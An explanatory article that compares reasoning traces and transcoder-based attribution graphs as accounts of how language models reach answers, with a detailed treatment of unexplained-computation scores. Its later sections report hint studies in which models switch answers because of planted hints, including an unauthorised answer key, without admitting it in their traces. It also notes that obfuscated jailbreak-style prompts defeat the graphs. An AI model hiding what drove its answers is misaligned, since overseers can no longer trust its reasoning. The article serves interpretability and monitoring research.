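# Measuring unexplained computation in reasoning traces and sparse replacement models

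## Two partial accounts of how a model reaches an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The calculation behind each pick involves far too many numbers for anyone to read, so researchers who want to know why a model gave a certain answer work from partial accounts. One common account is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer. Another is the *replacement model*, a copy of the original in which researchers have swapped some of the hard-to-read parts for parts that a person can often name. The people who study each account have their own ways of measuring how much it leaves out. Knowing how a model produces a single word helps in judging whether those measurements are related.

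### One token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it begins by turning each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat what happens next as a running total, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own. At any point it is simply the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and the layers communicate only through it. (The name is an unlucky one here, because elsewhere a *residual* means the part of a computation that an account leaves out.)

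The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. They determine which earlier positions to draw on, which is called the attention pattern, and separately determine what to copy from those positions. MLP layers work within a single position and pass its vector through a large collection of artificial neurons. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

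A model can do a lot in one such pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It does this without first writing anything about Texas.

### Many tokens

A model has a fixed number of layers, but some problems need more steps than others. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a single pass cannot carry out an open-ended search, in which each step depends on the last and the number of steps isn't known in advance. Written steps get round this limit by recording a partial result for the next pass to start from. In an idealised setting taken from Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer that may write a given number of intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing computation of that many steps.

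*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation as a loop in which the model reads the current text and appends its output. Only the text carries over from one pass to the next. (Real systems also store internal vectors to save time, but the model could recompute them from the tokens.) The paper compares this to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory is erased every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. Such a person would write down intermediate results, leave out the mental arithmetic and perhaps use private abbreviations, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

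Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, by writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to get to 42, but the list does not contain the rule that produced it. A different program could work out two numbers at a time and record only the second. Another could add ten to every number before recording it and subtract ten when reading it back. Its record would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the calculation would still work.

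These programs show that a trace can carry a hidden code, but they don't show that real traces do. How far real traces depart from their plain English reading has to be measured. Still, training often does little to prevent such departures. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rewards for a correct answer and the right output format, and that these rewards did not directly depend on what the trace said.

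When a reasoning model writes its answer, the prompt is still in its context, before the trace, and attention can retrieve information from either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) therefore distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can influence an answer, one through the trace and a shortcut that bypasses it.

### The account that researchers build

Instead of reading the trace, a researcher can examine the model's internal activity. A typical neuron takes part in many seemingly unrelated functions, so a list of active neurons explains very little. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) works around this with a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer under a penalty that keeps most of its units silent at any moment. These units, called *features*, often match something a person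 can name, such as a particular word, a sentiment or a planned rhyme. Researchers name a feature by looking at passages of text on which it is active. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to several, with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers build the replacement model by replacing the MLP layers with transcoders. They use it to draw an *attribution graph*, which shows, for one prompt and one output token, how the input tokens and active features influence one another and the output. For the Dallas prompt, the graph ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step,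 though the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The imitation is never exact. For each prompt, researchers calculate the difference between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's, and add it back as an *error node*. With the error nodes added and the attention patterns fixed to those of the original model, the patched model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt. Error nodes influence other nodes, but they have no inputs in the graph and no known interpretation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, calls this unobserved computation "dark matter". Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes.

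The trace is part of the model's computation, so changing it may change the answer. But the replacement model is a second network trained afterwards, and the original model runs the same without it.

### A planted hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a test that somewhat challenges both accounts. They have a model answer a multiple-choice question, then ask it the same question preceded by "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is…", completed with a randomly chosen option other than the model's first answer. The model takes its most probable token at every step, so if its answer changes to the professor's option, the added line caused the change rather than chance.

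Suppose a model is asked a multiple-choice question about what causes the seasons on Earth, and it picks C, the tilt of the Earth's axis. When the prompt starts with the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", the model writes, without mentioning the professor, that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse, that a planet receives more heat when it is closer to the Sun, and that the answer is therefore B, the changing distance from the Sun.

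The trace doesn't explain why the model switched from C to B, because it never makes clear that the professor's opinion tipped the choice, and what it does mention was equally true of the original prompt. One natural residual is therefore the influence that the text doesn't mention. Another is only the influence that bypassed the text, which could be much smaller. The added line may have led the model to make the argument about the ellipse, and that argument may then have produced the B. In that case the influence did pass through the text, even though no reader would find it there. Zaman and Srivastava report evidence that unmentioned hints act partly in this way.

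The replacement model would need a path from the tokens of the professor's line, through features people can name, to the output "B". It would also have to show why this path outweighed whatever favoured C. Researchers usually measure the residual here as the influence that starts at error nodes.

That measure also misses some computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", which is accurate but explains almost nothing. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because attention selected the option and the method takes attention patterns as given. No error node marks that gap. The professor's line also points to a lettered option, so a graph of the switch could easily have the same gap. It may also have a more basic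 problem, since a graph covers only one output token. A graph for the final "B" might show only that the model copied the letter from the end of its own trace, while the professor's line had its effect several sentences earlier, where the argument about the ellipse began.

### Plausible, faithful, sufficient, covering

Much of the disagreement over both accounts comes from running together four properties that an explanation can have separately.

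An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader. The trace about the ellipse is plausible to a reader who doesn't remember school astronomy, but it is not valid in Nwadike and colleagues' sense, because its conclusion does not follow under the rules of the subject. An interpretation of a feature can also be plausible but wrong. Ameisen and colleagues report that, judging from text examples alone, they took a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5.

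A *faithful* explanation agrees with the computation that produced the answer. Whether the seasons trace is faithful depends on whether the argument about the ellipse affected the answer, which a reader cannot see. If the model had settled on B as soon as it processed the professor's line, the argument played no part. This does seem to happen, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. For replacement models, Ameisen and colleagues speak of mechanistic faithfulness, and the worry is that a transcoder produces the right outputs through a different computation from the original model's. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with one transcoder per layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version combined these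 repeated steps into one. If the original model does repeat these steps, the simpler cross-layer graph is less faithful.

An explanation is *sufficient to predict the answer* if someone who had only the explanation could name the answer. The seasons trace easily meets this standard because it ends with the answer, B. Jia and colleagues write this as a low value of H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the trace C is known. They add that a low value does not show that the model relied on the trace. The replacement model does less well. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model without error correction, on prompts chosen to leave out the easiest predictions, and its next token matched the original model's half the time.

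Finally, an explanation may not *cover* everything that mattered. The seasons trace, for example, leaves out the professor. Zaman and Srivastava think that hint tests regularly misclassify such omissions as unfaithfulness. They argue that transformer computation is parallel and spread out, so any step-by-step narrative has to compress it and can omit a factor even if everything it includes is accurate. This seems right in general, but it is less reassuring here because the omitted factor changed the answer.

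Jia and colleagues formalize covering as the requirement that I(P; A | C) be close to zero, meaning that the prompt P adds almost no information about the answer A once the trace C is known. This *screening condition* catches a trace that argues for option C and precedes an answer of B, but it does not catch the trace about the ellipse. I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C), so a trace that fixes the answer by itself meets the condition automatically, even if it never mentions the professor. Jia and colleagues describe their properties as logically independent, but these two are not quite independent when one model supplies the probabilities for both.

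### Forty percent of what?

They call the screening condition "completeness", the term most likely to confuse readers who move between the two literatures. Ameisen and colleagues compute a *completeness score* for attribution graphs, based on how much of each node's input comes from non-error nodes. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports a third use, by Barez and colleagues, who treat completeness as one component of faithfulness. When Zaman and Srivastava call a trace incomplete, they mean it omits a factor. From here on, "completeness score" refers only to the graph measure.

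Even within one literature, the unexplained share depends on the measure used. Ameisen and colleagues give an example graph with a completeness score of 0.80 and a *replacement score* of 0.61. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The unexplained share of this graph is therefore 20 percent by completeness and 39 percent by replacement score.

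Suppose that a model's traces mention the professor in 60 percent of the cases in which the added line changed the answer, and don't in the other 40 percent. This 40 percent is not directly comparable to the 39 percent. The 40 percent is a share of cases, each scored yes or no, while the 39 percent is a share of the influence on one token of one prompt, inside one graph. Replacing the 40 percent with an estimate of how much of the prompt's influence bypasses the trace would make both figures shares of influence, but they would still measure different things. Influence that bypasses the trace may run through features that anyone can name, and influence that passes through the trace may depend on error nodes at every step.

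## How replacement models score what they leave out

The same error nodes leave the example graph 20 percent unexplained when measured by completeness and 39 percent when measured by replacement score. The figures differ because completeness is based on each node's immediate inputs, while the replacement score is based on whole paths back to the prompt. Following the method from the transcoder's training to the final calculation helps show what each figure misses.

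### Training the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for each layer of the original model. At each layer, the encoder, a matrix of learned weights, turns the residual stream vector into one number per feature. The JumpReLU function then sets every number below a threshold to zero. The remaining numbers are the feature activations, *a*.

An active feature writes to the output of its own layer's MLP and to the outputs of all later ones, with separate learned weights *W* for each. The transcoder's reconstruction ŷ of the MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write there:

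ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. The error is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the real MLP output, added up over all layers. The penalty for each feature *i* is λ tanh(c ‖W_i‖ a_i), where a_i is the feature's activation, ‖W_i‖ is the combined length of its output weights, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong activation adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty works roughly like a count of active features. The transcoder could always reduce its error by using more features, but the resulting explanation would be longer.

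The largest transcoder for the 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7 percent. These percentages are the simplest available measure of what a transcoder leaves out, but they give equal weight to errors of the same size, whether those errors change the answer or have no effect on later layers.

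### Substituting and correcting

In the full replacement model, the reconstruction replaces every MLP output, and the attention layers work as usual. The first reconstruction is slightly wrong, so the next layer's features are computed from a slightly wrong stream, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. The transcoder also never received such distorted inputs in training. This is why the 18-layer replacement model matched the original's next token only half the time.

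That is too inaccurate for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues use an error-corrected version for each prompt, which they call the *local* replacement model. They treat the error terms as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales the stream before it enters each layer.

The local model would match the original exactly even if its transcoder had no active features, because the error terms would then contain every MLP output in full. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder is good. The scores try to measure how much of the computation the features account for and how much the error terms do.

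In the attribution graph, an edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Freezing makes these connections linear, so a feature's input before the threshold is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

The graph has one error node for each token position in each layer, representing the part of the MLP output that the replacement model misses. The original model computed this part from the prompt too, but error nodes have no incoming edges by convention, so they look like a separate source of information. An error share of 39 percent therefore means that the graph doesn't show how 39 percent of the influence got from the prompt to the output.

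### From edges to shares of influence

To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. This gives a matrix A in which each node's incoming shares add up to 1.

A drawback of taking absolute values is that the shares in A include inputs that cancel each other out. Suppose a feature receives +10 from another feature and −9 from an error node. Its net input is 1, but A assigns 53 percent of the influence to the other feature and 47 percent to the error node. The paper mentions setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give the error node no share in this example.

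A records only single steps. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence over two steps, and A³ gives the influence over three. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. Since the graph has no loops, the series ends after a finite number of terms. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, researchers average their rows of B, weighted by each token's probability.

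A small invented graph shows how the scores work. Feature 1 takes all its input from the prompt. Feature 2 takes 0.8 of its input from feature 1 and 0.2 from an error node. The output takes 0.75 from feature 2 and 0.25 from another error node.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt. The only path from the prompt runs through both features, so the score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The other 0.40 comes from the errors, with 0.25 reaching the output directly and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 reaching it through feature 2.

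The completeness score is the average non-error share of the nodes' inputs, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output has weight 1 and a non-error share of 0.75. Feature 2 has weight 0.75 and a share of 0.8, and feature 1 has weight 0.60 and a share of 1. The weighted shares add up to 1.95 and the weights to 2.35, so the score is about 0.83.

### Why longer paths separate the scores

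Both scores can be described by a random walk backwards through this graph from the output. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs, with probability equal to that input's share, and it stops at a node with no inputs. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at the prompt. The completeness score is the share of steps, over many walks, that do not land on an error node.

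A walk can land on an error node at most once, because it ends there, but it can take many good steps first. The two scores are therefore tied together by a simple formula:

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / average number of steps

In the invented graph, the average walk has 2.35 steps, and 0.40 / 2.35 is 0.17, as expected. If every node in a single chain took 10 percent of its input from an error node, the completeness score would be 0.90 at any chain length, but the replacement score would fall from 0.81 with two steps to 0.48 with seven.

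The published example follows this pattern. With the cross-layer transcoder, its completeness score was 0.80 and its replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.78 and 0.37 for the same prompt. By the formula, the average walk has about 2 steps in the first graph and 2.9 in the second. Errors supply almost the same share of a typical node's input in both graphs, but paths in the per-layer graph are longer, so errors can enter at more steps. Direct measurements in the paper also show longer paths with per-layer transcoders. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

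The increase in score from 0.37 to 0.61 may overstate the gain in understanding. If the original model takes the repeated steps that the cross-layer transcoder combines, part of the increase comes from leaving those steps out.

The completeness score also depends on which nodes are included in the average. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definitions and averages only over nodes that have inputs. Including the prompt tokens and error nodes, and treating them as fully explained because no error feeds into them, would raise the invented graph's completeness score from 0.83 to 0.88. The published pair of 0.80 and 0.61 fits the first convention much better, because under the second the average walk would have only about one step, which leaves no room for features between the prompt and the output.

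The open-source library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs for open models in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Its PyPI page does not specify how it weights nodes without inputs, so users may want to check the code before comparing the library's completeness scores with published ones. By default, the library also traces back from up to ten possible output tokens, whereas Zhuo and colleagues score only the most probable one.

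### Scores for an open model

Zhuo and colleagues trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. The transcoders differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. They averaged the scores over 100 prompts that the model completes correctly, excluding prompts where the completion is a common word, already appears in the prompt or is too easy to predict.

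| Limit on active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds and a penalty (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Fixed total for each training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Fixed total across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

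The best completeness score here is 0.90, compared with 0.80 in the earlier example, yet the replacement scores are nearly the same, at 0.62 and 0.61. The formula suggests that this is because the average walk in the Qwen graphs has roughly 4 steps, about twice as many as in the 18-layer example. This is approximate, since the Qwen figures are averages over many graphs. So the higher completeness score doesn't mean that errors have less influence on the output.

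The table also shows that a better reconstruction does not guarantee a better graph. The JumpReLU transcoder has the largest unexplained variance but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which offer more paths for influence.

A graph can get a perfect replacement score without making the model easier to understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built attribution graphs directly from a model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones. They note that keeping all the neurons gives a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error nodes, but it is as hard to read as the model that the transcoder was supposed to simplify. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active features and some evidence that people can interpret them.

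Researchers usually don't read the whole graph. They prune it to the most influential nodes and edges, and they can recompute the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. For one graph, in which the model completes an invented acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Their default setting produces the 55-node graph, which is 30 percent incomplete by this score, partly because of the transcoder and partly because nodes were removed to make the graph readable.

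### Why the model looked where it did

Even an unpruned graph with no error nodes would leave some things out. The largest omission is probably how the model determines where attention heads read from, because the method takes these attention patterns as given.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly links the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally" but leaves out how the model found the right word to copy. The graph for the multiple-choice question about World War II has the same problem.

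*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fill this gap. How strongly an attention head reads from a position depends on the product of two vectors, one from the reading position (the query) and one from the position being read (the key). If both vectors are written as sums of features, their product is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph to find out which heads to examine.

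For the World War II question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. These heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more so when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and, in some runs, adding them to option A or C. They report that these interventions confirmed the mechanism. In the Sally example, they kept the relevant heads from matching on the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

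The multiple-choice result is relevant to hint tests. Suppose the line about the Stanford professor activates a "correct answer" feature on option B. The attention heads would then read from option B, and a graph with frozen attention would show a clear path from the letter B to the output. The graph could have an excellent replacement score even though it omits the professor's influence, which ran through the attention pattern. Hints may not actually work this way, but Kamath and colleagues found that heads do read from the option marked correct when the model answers an ordinary question.

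Their method has its own drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, they replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a vector from a few features instead of predicting a layer's output from its input. They had tried alternatives closer to the original method, but these accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. With the autoencoders, influence through the MLP layers is no longer linear, so it may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the exact prompt. Positions also compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation of where a head attends has to cover why it did not attend elsewhere. The method provides the relevant numbers, but researchers still have to search them by hand.

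### Features that are silent or badly named

An edge's weight is proportional to the activation of its source, so an inactive feature contributes nothing to the graph, even when its inactivity explains the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, explaining the error requires finding out why the "can't answer" features were inactive. By default, the graph leaves those features out, and their omission lowers neither score.

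Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. A hint test already includes a prompt with the hint and one without, so the same comparison would be natural. With only a single prompt, there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

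The scores also count a path through a feature as explained whether or not anyone understands the feature. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between their labels and what features really represent another major source of error. Their labels are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a true "say 'during'" feature, which would be active on all twelve. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features tended to become more specific as the transcoder grew.

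A larger transcoder reduces the measured residual, but it may also split a simple idea into many narrow features that a researcher has to group by hand. This takes judgement, and error nodes don't measure mistakes in the grouping.

### Mechanisms the transcoder invents

A transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could still use a different method from the original model's, and would then give wrong outputs on unusual prompts. Its graphs for ordinary prompts would have no error nodes.

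Testing for this requires intervening in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph had assigned to each pair of features was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. A feature's influence through the graph also predicted its effect on the output better than the strength of its direct edge or its activation did.

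This experiment gives fairly good support for using influence to decide which features matter, but weaker support for the shares themselves, since a ranking can be right when the sizes are wrong. It removed features but not error nodes, so it doesn't test whether the influence assigned to error nodes is equally accurate, and both scores depend on that accuracy.

A second experiment compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers made the same small change to the activity of both models and measured how similar the effects were. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the effects point in the same direction, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Agreement worsened with every further layer, gradually for the direction of the effects, but their size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen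 normalisation denominators are partly responsible for the errors in size.

Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and more clearly worse on size, even though their replacement and completeness scores were better. A falling residual therefore does not show that the replacement model is becoming more like the original.

The successful interventions on individual graphs, such as the one that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", remain good evidence for the mechanisms they tested. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that these experiments are almost certain to show a direct effect of one feature on the next, because the experiments keep attention fixed and the connection is linear. The real test is whether the effect continues to later features and to the output. The researchers also often had to push a feature well below zero, not just switch it off, to change the model's answer.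 They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

Shabalin and Piotrowski are more sceptical. They compared how an MLP layer's output and its transcoder's output respond to very small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity between the two responses was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that each closely match a single neuron of the original model. The remaining features alone gave a similarity of about 0.05.

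They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and these accounted for 13.7 percent of feature activations. If most features depend on the starting weights, it is hard to regard them all as parts of the original model. Yet some are easy to interpret, such as features for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picks out. A feature can apparently have a clear meaning without corresponding to a step in the model's own computation.

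These results mostly concern single-layer transcoders and cover only responses to tiny changes. Features that match known arithmetic neurons also passed a stricter test. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of these features in a Llama model, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. The doubt is mainly about features that match no neuron.

Zhuo and colleagues cite an observation by Lange and colleagues that training encourages a cross-layer transcoder to do work in early layers, because a feature there can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder had an average of 13.8 active features in layer 3 and only 0.9 in the last layer, whose output it reconstructed partly from earlier features. If the original model does that work in its late layers, the graph puts it in the wrong place.

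Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. This seems weaker to me than their other evidence, because a feature that correctly summarises computation spread over several layers would not need to resemble any single neuron.

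### What the error nodes contain

For a given prompt, the same transcoder always produces the same error, so an error node is not random in the ordinary sense. The error matters more if it carries information that the model uses than if it is a collection of small inaccuracies with little effect on the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware that searches for passwords, with the letters scrambled and oddly capitalised. The model refused. In the graph for this prompt, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from. The transcoder failed to represent whatever in the model's processing of those words led to the refusal, probably because the prompt was very different from the text the transcoder was trained on.

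The method's failure on unusual prompts is worrying because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write them. It also means an average score for ordinary text may be a poor guide to the graph for an unusual prompt. Ameisen and colleagues computed their averages on 260 short passages of ordinary training text.

Results from larger transcoders also suggest that part of what a small transcoder leaves out is regular enough for a larger one to learn. If the errors were pure noise, adding features should do little to reduce them. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11 percent of its value, and that doubling the number active at once reduced it by about 9 percent. At 11 percent per doubling, however, it would take about six doublings, or 64 times as many features, to halve the unexplained variance.

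The errors also vary by layer. With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained variance in the Qwen model was between about 5 and 12 percent in the first few layers, more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 percent in the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label. If the same is true of Qwen, the errors are largest in the layers a reader would most want explained, although a large unexplained variance does not by itself show that the missing part matters.

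Some evidence suggests that much of the variance that replacement models miss is harmless. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a model's most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction for their output. This replacement model predicted the original's outputs better than the transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much larger. When they added further terms to the correction, the reconstruction improved but the predictions did not. At least part of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems not to affect the model's behaviour, and the same may be true of part of what it misses.

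The error nodes are probably a mixture of two kinds, in proportions that can differ greatly between prompts. The replacement score partly separates the two because it weights errors by their estimated influence on the output instead of their size. But it cannot distinguish one error node that contains the reason for a refusal from many error nodes whose small effects add up to the same share of influence.

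## How often traces admit the influence of a planted hint

Error nodes in an attribution graph show some of what the graph leaves unexplained, because they hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. A reasoning trace has no equivalent, and nobody has a full list of what influenced an answer to check the trace against. Researchers therefore plant one influence themselves, a hint, and check whether the trace mentions that it played a part.

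Young (2026) follows the usual procedure in *Lie to Me*. As in the test with the Stanford professor, he asks a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. In his study, the hint always points to a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, he counts the case as influenced. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The hint-acknowledgment rate is the share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

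### What the denominator leaves out

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions, running each question once with each of five kinds of written hint. Of the 29,880 hinted runs, 10,276 (about a third) counted as influenced.

The other two thirds drop out, sometimes because the model kept its first answer or moved to a third option, and sometimes because it had chosen the hinted option before it saw the hint. In the latter case, the hint may have made the model more confident, but the test cannot detect this because the answer stayed the same.

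*CRoS* (2026) uses a narrower denominator, counting only questions that the model first answered correctly and then got wrong in the way the hint suggested. This makes it easier to attribute the change to the hint rather than to the model's confusion about the question.

Some answers would have changed regardless of what the hint said. A model that samples its tokens may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Always choosing the most probable token removes this randomness, but adding any line to the prompt can still change the answer when two options are almost equally probable.

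The number of answers that move to options the hint did not mention gives a rough estimate of how many move to the hinted option by chance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions with four options each, 120 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to one of the two remaining options. Chance seems to move about 20 answers to each option, so the hint's content probably accounts for about 100 of the 120. If 30 traces admit the hint's influence, the raw rate is 25 percent (30/120) and the corrected rate is 30 percent (30/100). The correction assumes that chance moves are spread evenly over the options and that none of the 20 traces for chance moves mentions the hint.

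Other researchers handle chance differently. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, subtracts a baseline measured without hints from the rate at which a model follows a hint without disclosing it. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5, both from OpenAI. A model can score low either by disclosing hints or by ignoring them, so these figures are not hint-acknowledgment rates.

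### From Turpin to Young

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features to the worked examples in a prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the right answer, and tested models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their traces.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces, mention planted hints significantly more often than other models do. The difference held for different kinds of hint and after they accounted for false positives. They suspect that rule-based rewards in training encourage models to mention the hints.

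Later work most often compares its results with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers put six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to *Lie to Me*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had influenced the model, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

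Young's papers quote these figures inconsistently. One passage gives 39 percent for both models, and another describes DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent as its rate for sycophantic hints alone, meaning hints that invite the model to agree with somebody. The most common reading, that 25 and 39 percent are overall rates, is probably right.

Chen and colleagues also found that training with rewards for correct outcomes only modestly raised the rates at which traces admitted a hint's influence, before the rates levelled off. Where this training led models to exploit hints more, the traces mentioned using them less than 2 percent of the time. These results give little support to Chua and Evans's suspicion about rewards.

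Young's own rates are much higher. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues.

Young suggests three reasons for this difference. His hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The wording of the hints could matter a great deal, because one of them gives an answer obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key and explicitly tells the model to use it. An instruction like that would naturally come up in the trace.

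### Three classifiers, one set of traces

Testing how much the judge matters is easier, because different judges can classify the same traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 influenced cases. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, called the pipeline, starts with the same patterns, and if none matches, three language models decide by majority vote. The third is Claude Sonnet 4 on its own. The pattern search found acknowledgments in 74.4 percent of cases, the pipeline in 82.6 percent and Sonnet in 69.7 percent.

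The 74.4 percent figure is doubtful. It agrees with Young's results for each model, but his results for each kind of hint average about 82 percent when weighted by the number of cases. The two figures cover the same traces, so they cannot both be right. If the higher one is correct, the three language models added almost nothing to what the text patterns found. The other two totals match Young's case counts, which he breaks down as follows.

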